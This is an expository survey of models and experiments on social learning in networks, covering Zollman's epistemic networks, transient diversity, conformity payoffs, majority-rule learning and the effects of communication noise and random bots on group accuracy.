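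When agents observe larger samples and the state seldom changes, most of them usually take the same action. After a change they keep taking the old action for a while, then switch to the new one very quickly. Lévy and colleagues find that when signals are perfect, people do no better than if they had nobody to observe, however many past actions they see. Everyone who buys a perfect signal gets the same answer, so dissent vanishes soon after a consensus forms. Less accurate signals can produce a better outcome because some buyers get the wrong answer and choose the unpopular action. These errors slow the move to complete agreement and maintain a small minority whose number can grow when the state changes.

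A planner who could tell everyone what to do would get close to the ideal, with very few people paying for signals and the consensus nearly always right. Equilibrium falls short of this because a person who pays for a signal ignores its value to those who later see her choice.

### Different kinds of evidence

In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak model people who estimate a changing quantity, rather than choose between two actions, using private signals and their neighbours' past estimates. New signals keep arriving, so nobody gets stuck on one estimate, but a neighbour's estimate mixes recent information with old. Averaging many neighbours' estimates removes their individual errors but not the outdated information they share.

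Suppose the quantity is the best date for sowing. Long experience points to 10 April, but last year the best date was really 20 April. Neighbours with good instruments gave last year's conditions a weight of 0.8 and the old date 0.2, so on average they say 18 April. A farmer who sees only neighbours of this kind can't tell how much of that figure is out of date, even if she has thousands of them. Now suppose she also has neighbours with poor instruments, who gave each date a weight of one half and say 15 April. The three-day difference between the groups arises because one group relies more on the old date. If she knows the weights, she can work out that she should add two thirds of the difference to the better group's estimate:

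$$18+\tfrac{2}{3}(18-15)=20$$

She has recovered last year's date exactly, by giving the worse-informed group a negative weight.

This invented example shows what Dasaratha and colleagues mean by *signal diversity*. People with many neighbours can learn almost as well as possible only if those neighbours' signals are independent and come from sufficiently different distributions. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that people must be sophisticated enough to use the differences to filter out old information. If either condition fails, learning can fall far short of what is possible, even in networks where people would learn a fixed state efficiently. For example, a farmer who simply averaged her two groups of neighbours would sow on 16 or 17 April, further from the right date than if she had listened only to the better group.

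## Communities of scientists testing rival theories

A scientist choosing between two theories faces much the same problem as a farmer choosing between two crops, and a research community can lock itself into the worse theory in the same way. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used the Bala–Goyal model to study how much scientists should know about one another's work. Bala and Goyal's theorems are mostly about very large societies, but Zollman simulated groups the size of a few laboratories.

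He begins with four medical researchers whose confidence that a new treatment is better than the established one is 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. The two optimists test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but each of them gets a discouraging result that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. The chance of two such results was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Once all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher is only 46 per cent confident, so nobody tests the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, she would still have been 56 per cent confident and run another trial. She would then have had a one in three chance of never giving up, by the random-walk formula used earlier for a single farmer.

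### Simulating a small research community

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) describes the numbers Zollman used. Everyone knows that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the researchers don't know whether its success rate is 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, and each starts with a random belief about which it is. In every round, each researcher gives 1,000 patients the treatment she favours, then updates her belief using her own results and her neighbours'. A run ends when everyone uses the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

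Zollman ran each network 10,000 times. He compared the ring, the complete network and the *wheel*, which is a ring with one researcher linked to everyone. At every size he tried, up to about a dozen researchers, the ring found the better treatment most often, the wheel came second and the complete network last. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. As the groups grew, the complete network became faster and the other two slower.

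He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks of six succeeded in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of runs, and their successful runs took roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds on average, depending on the network. The share of possible links present in a network predicted its success better than any other common measure. Inequality in the number of links made no difference, so in these small groups the royal researcher does harm by adding links rather than by being at the centre.

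The reliability of a complete network can be worked out approximately without a simulation. Everybody sees the same evidence, so the researcher who started out most optimistic is the last to give up. If her initial belief is b, and b is above one half, the chance that the evidence ever drags her down to one half is about (1 − b)/b. Averaging over random initial beliefs gives, for N researchers,

$$P(\text{success})\approx 2\left(1-2^{-N}\right)-\frac{N}{N-1}\left(1-2^{-(N-1)}\right)$$

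For comparison, researchers who work alone and pool their results only at the end each have a 31 per cent chance (1 − ln 2) of sticking with the better treatment for good, and one who does can eventually convince the rest.

| Researchers | Share everything from the start | Work alone, then share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 67% |
| 6 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | practically 100% |

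These figures are approximations calculated for this report, but they fit the simulations well. For 100 researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found success rates of 99.12 per cent on the complete network and 100 per cent on the ring. Even on Zollman's very hard problem, the table shows only a small gain from keeping people apart, about eight percentage points for a group of six or ten and less than one for a group of a hundred.

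Zollman compared runs on the complete six-researcher network with runs on the most reliable network of that size. About four times as many researchers in the complete network changed treatment after disappointing results from the new one. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. Sharing results had pulled everyone's beliefs closer to one half, so slightly more bad results were enough to make them switch. If the old treatment is better, the group always ends up using it, and extra links only make this happen sooner.

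### Disagreement that lasts long enough

In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman argued that such a group needs *transient diversity*. The researchers should disagree for long enough to test both theories properly, and then stop disagreeing. Reducing the links between researchers can achieve this, as can making them more stubborn.

In the 2010 version, a researcher's belief about a theory is represented as a tally of imaginary past successes and failures. A researcher who starts with three successes and one failure expects a success rate of 75 per cent. If the theory then succeeds in only four of ten trials, her estimate drops to 7/14, or 50 per cent. Had she started with 300 successes and 100 failures, it would drop only to 74 per cent, and she would go on testing the theory for a long time. Zollman's researchers began with tallies between 0 and 4. When he gave them more extreme starting beliefs, some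 of them kept testing a theory despite unlucky early results, even though everyone saw all the results.

The two remedies, stubbornness and sparse connections, don't combine well. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O’Connor, 2022) points out that a group with both learns so slowly that it looks like one that will never agree.

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused them. A 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s. Wu and O'Connor suggest that if fewer people had known of that study, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria and found them sooner. This is a plausible reading of one case, but it can't show how often scientists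 abandon good theories in this way.

### Only when the problem is hard

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for all parameter settings. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this for the ring and the complete network. They varied the success rate of the better theory from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the number of researchers from 4 to 100, usually with at least 10,000 runs per setting.

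With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was already below two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51, and it had disappeared at 0.525. The advantage was larger when each round contained fewer trials. It shrank as the group grew, while the delay got worse. On the hardest problem, a hundred researchers took 20 rounds on the complete network and 1,977 on the ring, and the ring's advantage was less than one percentage point.

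A single batch of 1,000 patients shows why. If the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time, fewer than half the patients recover in about 46 per cent of batches, so a batch is hardly better than a coin toss. At 51 per cent, a quarter of batches mislead in this way, and at 52.5 per cent only one in twenty do. If five researchers pool their batches at 52.5 per cent, the chance that the total misleads them falls to about one in 5,000, so there is little need for a sparse network to limit the spread of misleading results.

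The size of the difference between the theories therefore matters only relative to how much evidence arrives before people reconsider. One trial at 52.5 per cent is as informative as 625 trials at 50.1 per cent. If ten fully connected researchers reconsidered after each patient instead of after a thousand, the approximation above implies that in about one run in ten they would abandon a treatment that works 52.5 per cent of the time. A rule that nobody changes course before a large trial is complete could have much the same effect as a sparse network.

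Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable than the ring, so Zollman's ranking may hold everywhere, even where the difference is too small to detect. They also agree that transient diversity is necessary in all the models they discuss. But they find the advice to share less odd, because it applies to small communities with small samples and theories that are hard to tell apart, and these communities need data most. They prefer stubbornness, exploration or stricter standards of evidence, which let scientists use all the available data. Zollman now writes that diversity has little benefit when problems are easy, since individuals are likely to solve those on their own. Nobody knows how many real research communities face problems hard enough for the effect to appear.

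### Scientists who also want to agree

Charles Maitland, physician to Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, knew in the early 1720s that variolation, the practice of deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox, protected them from the disease. But he hesitated to perform it in front of other English physicians. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) uses him as an example of a scientist who knows the truth but doesn't act on it.

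They add a conformity payoff to Zollman's 2010 model. Let a be the number of a scientist's neighbours who used theory A in the last round, b the number who used theory B, and E the success rate she expects from a theory. Her payoff from A is

$$u_A = k(a-b)+E_A$$

and her payoff from B is the same with the letters exchanged. She therefore uses A, even if she thinks it worse, whenever 2k(a − b) is greater than E_B − E_A. Suppose she correctly believes that A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and B 55 per cent. At k = 0.1, a majority of one among her neighbours is worth 0.2 to her, four times as much as the better theory.

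The main simulations put ten scientists on random connected networks, with five trials per round. At k = 0.0005, the whole group ended up using the better theory in 96 per cent of runs. At k = 0.1, it settled on the better theory in only 55 per cent of runs and on the worse one in 44 per cent. With strong conformity, the theory that is more popular at the start tends to win, whatever its quality. The effect is clearer when there are more theories to choose from. At k = 0.5, groups found the best of three theories 34 per cent of the time, the best of four 25 per cent and the best of five 19 per cent, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88 per cent of the time.

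At k = 0.1, everyone in the group used the same theory in 99 per cent of runs, but everyone also believed it was the better one in only about 16 per cent. In the others, at least one member was in Maitland's position or was using the right theory against her own judgement.

Conformity can also split a community and leave half of it worse off. Suppose two groups of five, each fully connected, are joined by a single link, and one group uses A while the other uses B. The A-user on the link sees results for both theories, so she learns that B is better. But four of her neighbours use A and only one uses B, so if k is above about 0.008 she stays with A, however certain she becomes. The other four in her group never see a trial of B. Unlike the clover and barley villages, the two groups stay different even though one theory is worse. In networks of this shape, Weatherall and O'Connor found lasting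 splits in 25 to 50 per cent of runs once k was large enough.

On a ring such a split can't last. A scientist at the border has one neighbour who favours each theory, so the two conformity payoffs cancel. She sees results for both theories and eventually chooses the better one, which moves the border to the next scientist. With strong conformity, the ring therefore did much better than the other networks. It helped mainly because scientists at a border could follow their evidence, whereas in Zollman's explanation a ring helps by slowing the spread of misleading results.

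Trembles would do little to help the conformists. In a group of ten fully connected scientists who all use A, with k = 0.1, occasional accidental trials of B would teach everyone that B is better. But, as with the two tractor couplings, none would switch alone. Each would wait until at least five of her nine neighbours used B, so five would have to slip in the same round. Five slips back to A would also be enough to break an agreement on B.

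### When colleagues hear only opinions

In Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, people don't see one another's evidence at all. At each turn, one agent receives a private signal about which of two claims is true and publicly declares for one of them. Her payoff from declaring for claim x is

$$U(x)=\alpha P(x)+(1-\alpha)N(x)$$

where P(x) is her probability that x is true, N(x) is the share of her neighbours currently declaring for x, and α is the weight she gives to the truth. The weights vary from person to person, and nobody knows anyone else's.

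Suppose the weights α are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent is 90 per cent sure of a claim that all her neighbours reject. She declares for it only if her α exceeds 1/(2 × 0.9), or 0.56, so there is a 44 per cent chance that she says what she thinks. If her neighbours are evenly split, she always says what she thinks. Others take this into account when they interpret her declaration. Somebody who contradicts all her neighbours must have strong evidence and care about the truth, so her declaration is the most informative kind, but such declarations are rare. On average, people learn most from those whose neighbours are divided.

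Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents for 100 turns, with 10,000 runs per setting. The ring gave the most accurate beliefs and the star the least accurate, with the complete and random networks in between. This ranking reflects how easily an agent's neighbours can split evenly, which leaves her without pressure towards either side. Each outer agent on a star has only one neighbour, so she is always under pressure from one side. On a ring near consensus, a single dissenter is enough to split the neighbours of the agents on either side of her. The complete network is the most informative only when the whole population is about evenly divided.

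Conformity delays learning in Mohseni and Williams's model, but everyone eventually comes to believe and declare the truth, whatever the network. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, conformity can keep scientists wrong for ever. The results differ because Mohseni and Williams's agents receive signals regardless of what they declare, signals can be arbitrarily strong, and some agents care almost entirely about the truth. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, nobody gets any evidence about a theory that nobody is testing.

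Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, study a similar conflict using simulated agents that learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, instead of following a rule set in advance. Each agent may receive one noisy signal about a yes-or-no question. In each of 20 rounds, it sees its neighbours' latest guesses and can guess or abstain. It earns 0.1 for a right guess and loses 0.2 for a wrong one. It also earns 0.1 for matching a neighbour and loses 0.2 for contradicting one. Its total reward is a weighted average of the scores for accuracy and agreement.

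Seier and colleagues used three real networks: 1,000 users from the machine-learning community on the social media site Bluesky, 475 Twitter accounts of members of the US Congress, and 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Accuracy fell sharply once conformity made up more than about 70 per cent of the reward on the Bluesky network, and about 55 per cent on the Congress network. Past those points, both did worse than the Hadza network, although the Bluesky agents had received about four times as many signals in total. More of the Bluesky agents also guessed against their own beliefs. The researchers suggest this may be because conformists without a signal guess immediately instead of waiting, and in a large network these uninformed guesses may outweigh the informed ones.

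In the Hadza network, some conformity raised the number of correct guesses, but only midway through. An agent that cares only about the truth should abstain unless it is more than two-thirds sure, because the penalty for a wrong guess is twice the reward for a right one. An added reward for matching neighbours gets hesitant agents to guess sooner, and enough of their guesses are right to produce the increase.

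It is less clear how conformist real people are. On Bluesky, the pattern of who paid attention to whom best matched the model's agents when they gave conformity a weight of 80 per cent, which is above the level at which accuracy collapsed. But the comparison is based on likes and doesn't measure whether anyone was right, and the model failed to reproduce the attention patterns in Congress.

### Experimenting at random

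Scientists can deliberately produce the kind of evidence that the farmers in the Bala–Goyal model got by accident, through trembles. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, eight researchers usually choose the action with the better record but try the other one with a fixed probability.

In the model, one action always yields a reward of 0. The other yields 1 on average, but its rewards vary so much that the mean of fifty trials is below 0 more than one time in five. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at two rates of exploration. At 5 per cent, average rewards were higher in the ring than in the complete network, as in Zollman's original model, but at 35 per cent this was reversed. When people explore that often, the group can't lose a good theory for long, so nobody needs to be shielded from discouraging results, and more links spread the evidence faster. Both differences shrank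 when the better action was easier to recognise.

The drawback is that exploration at a fixed rate never stops. At a rate of 35 per cent, a community that has known the better action for years still gives up 35 per cent of what it could gain. Scientists can do better than people who explore only by mistake, because they can explore less as they become surer, or leave the exploring to a few. In Zollman's set-up, one laboratory that always tested the new treatment would remove lock-in altogether, as long as its results reached everyone. A researcher whose confidence in the new treatment had sunk to 40 per cent would return to it after about 50 rounds on average, even if no other laboratory was testing it. However, that laboratory would keep testing the new treatment even if it were worse.

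### Copying any better method

A different kind of randomness can help when scientists must find a good method among very many. Jingyi Wu, a philosopher of science, simulated communities of 100 scientists. Each scientist's method has 20 components, and each component has two versions, so there are about a million possible methods. How well a component works depends on some of the others, so many mediocre methods are *local peaks*, which no single change improves. In most rounds, each scientist tries one random change and keeps it if it helps. Every few rounds, the scientists also look at their neighbours' methods.

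Wu compared two ways of learning from neighbours. In one community, each scientist copied the best method she saw. In the other, each scientist picked at random among the methods she saw that were better than her own. Over 1,000 runs per setting, the scientists who copied the best method were ahead at first and agreed sooner, but those who copied any better method usually ended up with a higher score. When everyone copies the best method, they settle on the same few methods and abandon others that could have become better still after two or three changes.

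The rule's advantage over copying the best was largest in densely connected communities. More links made scientists who copied the best do markedly worse in the end, but hardly harmed those who followed the rule. The rule is therefore an alternative to restricting communication. It was less reliable when scientists copied in every round, because they moved on before they had explored methods similar to their new one.

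The rule requires little sacrifice compared with deliberate exploration, because a scientist never switches to a method worse than her own and only forgoes a larger immediate improvement. She still has a reason to break the rule, though. In a mixed community, those who copied the best did better early on and later shared in what the others had found. The rule delays agreement, but unlike a mistake, it cannot move a community away from a method that everyone already uses, because there is nothing better to copy.

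### What could work in practice

Wu and O'Connor compare the drawbacks of these and other proposals. They advise against limiting communication, because it slows learning even on easy problems, where it brings almost no benefit. It also risks splitting a field into camps and goes against the norm that scientists share their results. They make an exception for temporary separation. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked in isolation before comparing their pictures, so that one team's error could not influence the others. The benefit was independent checking of one result, rather than keeping rival theories alive.

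They are also wary of encouraging stubbornness. A little stubbornness helps a simulated community, and so does a little *confirmation bias*, the habit of paying more attention to evidence that fits one's beliefs. Too much leaves the community permanently divided, and nobody knows how to adjust a deep-seated trait by the right amount. Stubborn dissenters may also harm public trust, and industries have used scientific disagreement to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels.

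Funding is more promising, since a funding body can support unpopular work without anyone having to believe in it. It could give most of its money to the leading theories and a small share to the others, as a deliberate version of the occasional mistakes in the models. Where reviewers disagree about what is promising, Wu and O'Connor suggest a weighted lottery among the sound proposals. The lottery's randomness plays the same role as those mistakes, but the funder controls how much there is and can reduce it once the evidence is in.

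A laboratory full of specialised equipment can't change theories every year, so it may be better to give a few laboratories long-term grants. Their researchers bear a higher risk of finding nothing, and Wu and O'Connor think fairness may require compensating them. In medicine, a doctor may enrol patients in a trial only when it is uncertain which treatment is better, an ethical principle called *equipoise*. If the profession is divided, a funder can let each side test the treatment it favours. But once hardly anyone believes in a treatment, further trials may be unethical even if they would be informative.

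Public funders also control only part of research, since businesses pay for 72 per cent of research and development in the United States. Companies often read academic results without publishing their own. In Wu's simulations, a small group that does this reaches the truth more often than the scientists who share. The sharers have less evidence, so they spend longer testing doubtful theories, and the small group learns from those tests. Wu and O'Connor propose making companies publish their findings after a delay, which would let other scientists use them while leaving firms some reason to do the research.

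Wu and O'Connor also recommend promoting the work of scholars their fields have tended to ignore. In a related model by Wu, a dominant group that disregards a marginalised group's results learns less well, while the marginalised group, which sees everyone's results, learns better than it would if all listened to one another. The neglect creates transient diversity, but it is obviously unfair, and Wu and O'Connor do not think it worth preserving. Listening to the marginalised group would let the whole community use what that group has learned.

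## Experiments on networks and on noise

People in laboratory experiments follow their own rules, whereas simulated scientists follow the modeller's. The experimenter controls who sees whom and what each person earns, and in a few experiments also introduces errors in messages or choices at a chosen rate. In the cascade experiments described earlier, everyone saw everyone's guesses, but in other experiments each person can watch only some of the others.

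### Forty people and two bags

Most experiments on learning in networks have used groups of three to seven people. Choi and colleagues used groups of forty at the University of Valencia. A computer picked a green or a red bag at random. The green bag held seven green balls and three red ones, and the red bag held the reverse. Each subject privately drew one ball, which matched the bag's colour 70 per cent of the time, and guessed the bag. After each guess she saw her neighbours' guesses and guessed again, until she had made twelve. She got no further evidence and didn't learn the answer until the round was over. One of the twelve guesses, chosen at random, earned three euros if it was right.

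Four groups each played six rounds on each of the three networks, for a total of 24 rounds per network. The 24 sets of draws were the same on all three networks. Subjects had about four neighbours on average.

- In the *random network*, chance decided who was linked to whom.
- The *separate communities* were eight groups of five, with most of the possible links inside each group and few between groups.
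- In the *royal family* network, the subjects formed a ring in which each observed the next person, and everyone also observed the same three people.

| Network | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% (13 rounds) | 4% (1) | 42% (10) |
| Separate communities | 33% (8) | 0% (0) | 67% (16) |
| Royal family | 62% (15) | 21% (5) | 17% (4) |

"Consensus" here is much looser than unanimity. A round counts as a correct consensus if, on average over the last six guesses, the group closes more than 30 per cent of the gap between its initial number of right answers and forty. If 28 people start out right, an average of 32 right guesses is enough.

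The evidence that separate communities disagree more is strong. The evidence that the royal family network errs more is weaker, because it rests on five wrong rounds against one. In the regression that Choi and colleagues report, this difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. A simple exact test, which treats the rounds as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.19 (calculated here). This is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two networks were equally prone to error.

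The result is more believable than those counts suggest, because a simple rule predicts it almost exactly. Suppose each subject guesses whatever most of the people she sees, herself included, guessed last time, and tosses a coin if they are evenly split. Two members of the royal family saw only each other and the third member. From the second guess on, both therefore hold the view that most of the three started with, and they never change it. The third soon joins them. Everybody else sees three royal guesses, one other guess and her own, so the family outvotes her. The whole group goes wrong whenever at least two of the three royal balls are misleading, which has probability

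$$3\times0.3^2\times0.7+0.3^3=0.216$$

The observed rate was 21 per cent. A count of all forty balls would point to the wrong bag less than once in two hundred rounds.

The same rule accounts for the divided communities. In a community of five, three or more people draw a misleading ball about one time in six, so at least one of the eight communities starts with a wrong majority in about 76 per cent of rounds. Its members mostly see one another and may never find out that the other communities disagree. In 75 per cent of the rounds on this network, one community was almost entirely right while another was almost entirely wrong. On the random network, sets of five people chosen in the same way differed this much in only half the rounds.

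### How well the majority rule fits

The rule is a simple version of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In his model, people repeatedly replace their belief with an average of their own and their neighbours' beliefs. When people can see only their neighbours' guesses, and not their beliefs, averaging amounts to following the majority.

About 88 per cent of the guesses in Valencia fit the rule, but a subject who always repeated the colour of her own ball would have fitted it about 75 per cent of the time, and one who guessed at random about 60 per cent. Cases where the rules conflict are better evidence of which rule subjects followed. When the majority contradicted a subject's own ball, she stuck with the ball slightly more than a quarter of the time. Some subjects also had a better-informed neighbour, whom a fully rational player would follow even against the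 majority. They did so only about one time in ten.

Subjects also made mistakes. Bayesian reasoning and the majority rule give the same answer for the first two guesses, and subjects contradicted it about 10 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues treat these mistakes as random guesses, or trembles in action. Trembles this common leave much visible disagreement. If 28 of the forty balls point to the right bag and everyone means to guess that bag, a 10 per cent tremble leaves only 36 right guesses, two thirds of the way from 28 to 40. In simulations, players who followed the majority but trembled 10 per cent of the time on the random network and 15 per cent on the other two reached about as much agreement as the real subjects.

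Nobody varied the trembles in the experiment, so only the simulations can isolate their effect. Trembles also couldn't help the subjects in the way they help farmers who see harvests, because an accidental guess reveals nothing about the bag. If each royal subject trembles one time in ten, two of them do so together in about 3 per cent of guesses. That can reverse the whole group's guess, but it does so just as easily when the group is right as when it is wrong.

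Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, explain how following the majority can keep a small group wrong for ever. They call a group a *clan* if each member has more links inside it than outside. Once all the members of a clan agree, a member who follows the majority will keep agreeing with the others, whatever she sees outside the clan. If clans remain common as a network grows, some people stay wrong for ever, even though others reason perfectly and know that not everyone does.

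Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested whether people reason in a Bayesian way or follow the majority, using networks of seven people drawn from 665 villagers in India and 350 students at a university in Mexico City. In some cases a clan, meaning a closely linked group within the network, had agreed on a wrong guess that fully rational members would have abandoned. The villagers kept to the wrong guess 94.6 per cent of the time and the students 30.3 per cent. The researchers estimate that 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students reasoned in a Bayesian way, while the rest followed the majority. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the difference between the two populations is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that no single rule describes how everyone learns from their neighbours.

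Chandrasekhar and colleagues assume in their estimates that people don't allow for one another's mistakes. They couldn't fit a model in which people do, like the one Goeree and colleagues fitted to cascades, because the computation would take too long. They worked out that a calculation that takes four and a half hours for a network of three people would take about 377 million years for a network of seven.

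Villages may be especially prone to clans because people who rely on one another for loans and help often form small, tightly linked groups, and information may travel along the same links. Chandrasekhar and colleagues therefore suggest bringing different groups together, for example in village meetings, as well as spreading information widely. *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, a laboratory experiment by Brocas and Carrillo (2025), also found small groups that held on to wrong beliefs in larger networks where people had few local links.

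What people know about the network also affects how they behave. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, describe an experiment that Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel published in 2020. Groups of seven played on a star, a circle or a kite-shaped network, with signals that were right four times in seven. Some subjects saw the whole network, some knew only how many neighbours people had, and some knew only their own neighbours. The differences in behaviour between these conditions count against the simplest majority rule, which uses only the neighbours' last guesses.

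When subjects knew the whole network, the majority rule still predicted individual guesses better than Bayesian reasoning did. Grimm and Mengel improved the rule by giving a person's own signal more weight when her neighbours were also neighbours of one another. This is sensible because such neighbours have heard much of the same news, so giving each of them full weight would count it several times. The adjusted rule also did better than both standard models on two further networks.

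Agranov and colleagues ran games with 18 people on seven networks and conclude that neither model fits. Each game continued until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds, which gave information time to spread. People gave too little weight to their neighbours' first guesses and copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Adding random errors to the models, or mixing Bayesian players with majority followers, did not make them fit.

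In one of the networks Agranov and colleagues tested, a gatekeeper sees everybody. Nine people, including her, all see one another, and the other nine see only her. After the first guesses, she has more information than anyone else, so the others should copy her next guess. Often they didn't, and often she had ignored the majority and followed her own ball. The researchers then ran the game again without giving the gatekeeper a ball, and told everyone. Errors by gatekeepers who had started in the minority fell by more than 70 per cent, and the others copied her more. The group did better with one ball fewer because nobody had to wonder whether the gatekeeper was sticking to her own ball.

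A group can therefore go wrong by trusting a central person too much or too little. In Valencia, people gave the royal family's few draws too much influence. In the gatekeeper's network, a lot of information reached the centre, but people trusted it too little.

### Errors that reach one person and errors that reach everyone

Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, added errors to the messages between people. In their online experiment, 600 people in groups of four estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Before each estimate, each person saw a thermometer and, from the second round on, the other three people's previous estimates.

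The thermometer was always right, and the temperature never changed during a game. The task was hard only because people doubted what they saw. The researchers had told them that the thermometer might be unreliable. The temperature could also be anything from 50 to 250, with no mention of Celsius or Fahrenheit. Participants guessed about 16 degrees too low on average before seeing anyone else's estimate, perhaps because the higher readings seemed too hot for a room.

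One third of the groups saw one another's exact estimates. In another third, the computer changed each estimate by up to 5 degrees, separately for each person who received it, which Salahshour and colleagues call *comprehension noise*. In the remaining third, which had what they call *production noise*, the computer made the change before storing the estimate, so everyone who received it saw the same altered number.

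They counted a participant as part of a wrong consensus if, on average over the game, her estimates were within 5 degrees of the others' and at least 5 degrees from the true temperature. They also recorded how much of the game each group spent clustered around a wrong temperature.

| | No errors | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a wrong consensus | 4.1% (8 of 196) | 2.9% (6 of 204) | 7.5% (15 of 200) |
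| Average share of rounds a group spent in one | 16.2% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Groups that were ever in one | 53% | 49% | 54% |

The difference between separate and shared errors is statistically significant in a comparison of participants (p = 0.039), but that test treats members of the same group as if they were independent. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem and gives p = 0.016. In each of the three conditions, about half the groups entered a wrong consensus at some point, so the conditions differed mainly in how long groups stayed in one.

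On these measures, results with shared or separate errors do not differ reliably from results without errors. For time spent in wrong consensus, the p-value for shared errors against none is 0.28. For the percentages of participants, it is about 0.15 for shared errors and 0.53 for separate errors (calculated here with the test that Salahshour and colleagues used). Shared errors did clear harm early in the game, however, when 21.5 per cent of participants were in a wrong consensus, compared with 13 per cent without errors.

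### Why independent errors loosen agreement

Suppose four people all say 100 when the thermometer reads 115. If they see one another's estimates exactly, each sees that the others agree with her. If each person sees the others' estimates with separate errors, one may see 96, 103 and 104, and another 98, 101 and 95. The agreement looks weaker, and people have reasons to move in different directions, so their estimates may spread apart before settling again. If the errors are shared, one person's 100 may appear as 95 to all the others. They then have the same reason to lower their estimates, and may stay close together while moving further from the truth.

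The arithmetic is simple. Each person averages three messages, so what she sees is equally noisy in both cases. But the group as a whole receives twelve different errors when they are separate and only four when they are shared, each of which reaches three people. If an error is a whole number from −5 to 5, its variance is 10. The error in the group's average information then has variance

$$\frac{10}{12}\approx0.83 \quad\text{if errors are separate, and}\quad \frac{10}{4}=2.5 \quad\text{if they are shared.}$$

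Any two people in a group also have two sources in common. The errors in what they see should therefore have a correlation of 2/3 when errors are shared and zero when they are separate. Salahshour and colleagues measured correlations of 0.64 and 0.004.

People followed one another equally whether the errors were shared or separate. In each round, they closed about half the gap between their own estimate and the average they saw, compared with about a quarter when there were no errors. Shared errors did more damage because everyone was following the same mistake. As expected, shared errors predicted where a group's average estimate moved next and separate errors did not, although the difference between the two results is only suggestive (p = 0.083).

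Some of the evidence suggests that separate errors can be better than no errors. Once a group had reached a wrong consensus, its odds of leaving it were almost three times as high with separate errors as without any. People were less confident when messages were noisy, and less confident people paid more attention to others, which may have kept them revising their estimates.

The estimates themselves give less support. In the first round, before anyone had seen any messages, people with separate errors guessed 13.9 degrees too low on average, and people without errors 17.0. In the last six rounds, these figures were 9.2 and 12.4. Both groups therefore improved by about 4.7 degrees, and the group with separate errors had its three-degree advantage from the start. The later averages leave out a few extreme answers, which could affect the comparison. The experiment is much weaker evidence that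 separate errors help than that they do less harm than shared ones.

GPT agents in the same task became less confident when messages were noisy, but shared errors did not harm them as they harmed people.

All these errors are communication noise. Nobody entered a number she didn't intend, so the experiment did not test trembles in action. It still has some bearing on them because a tremble, like a shared error, looks the same to everybody who sees it. If people can see only one another's choices, a tremble might therefore pull several of them the same way. A tremble can also lead someone to try a neglected action by accident, but the experiment offers no evidence about that, since the thermometer gave the same reading whatever anyone guessed.

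### Random players in a colouring game

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) did add trembles in action. Groups of twenty had to colour a network so that no two neighbours had the same colour. Each player controlled one point and could choose green, orange or purple at any time, but saw only her neighbours' colours. The sooner the group succeeded, the more everyone earned, with no bonus if it took longer than five minutes.

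Players often get stuck even though they all want the same thing and a solution always exists. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange and a purple neighbour. Each will match somebody whichever colour she chooses, so neither has a reason to change. The conflict can end only if somebody else changes colour first, or if one of the two makes a change that doesn't immediately help her.

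In most sessions, three software players, or *bots*, replaced three people. In some sessions a bot always chose the colour least common among its neighbours, and in others it instead picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. These random picks were the trembles. The bots occupied the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones. Shirado and Christakis ran twenty sessions for each combination of randomness and position, and thirty with people only. In the table, a median of 300 seconds means that more than half the sessions ended without a solution.

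| Position of the bots | No random picks | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 12 of 20 solved, median 171 s | 17 of 20, 103 s | 10 of 20, 298 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 10 of 20, 267 s | 13 of 20, 159 s | 14 of 20, 71 s |
| Random | 9 of 20, 300 s | 11 of 20, 269 s | 10 of 20, 297 s |

Groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Only groups that included well-connected bots with 10 per cent noise did significantly better, with a median of 103 seconds (p = 0.015).

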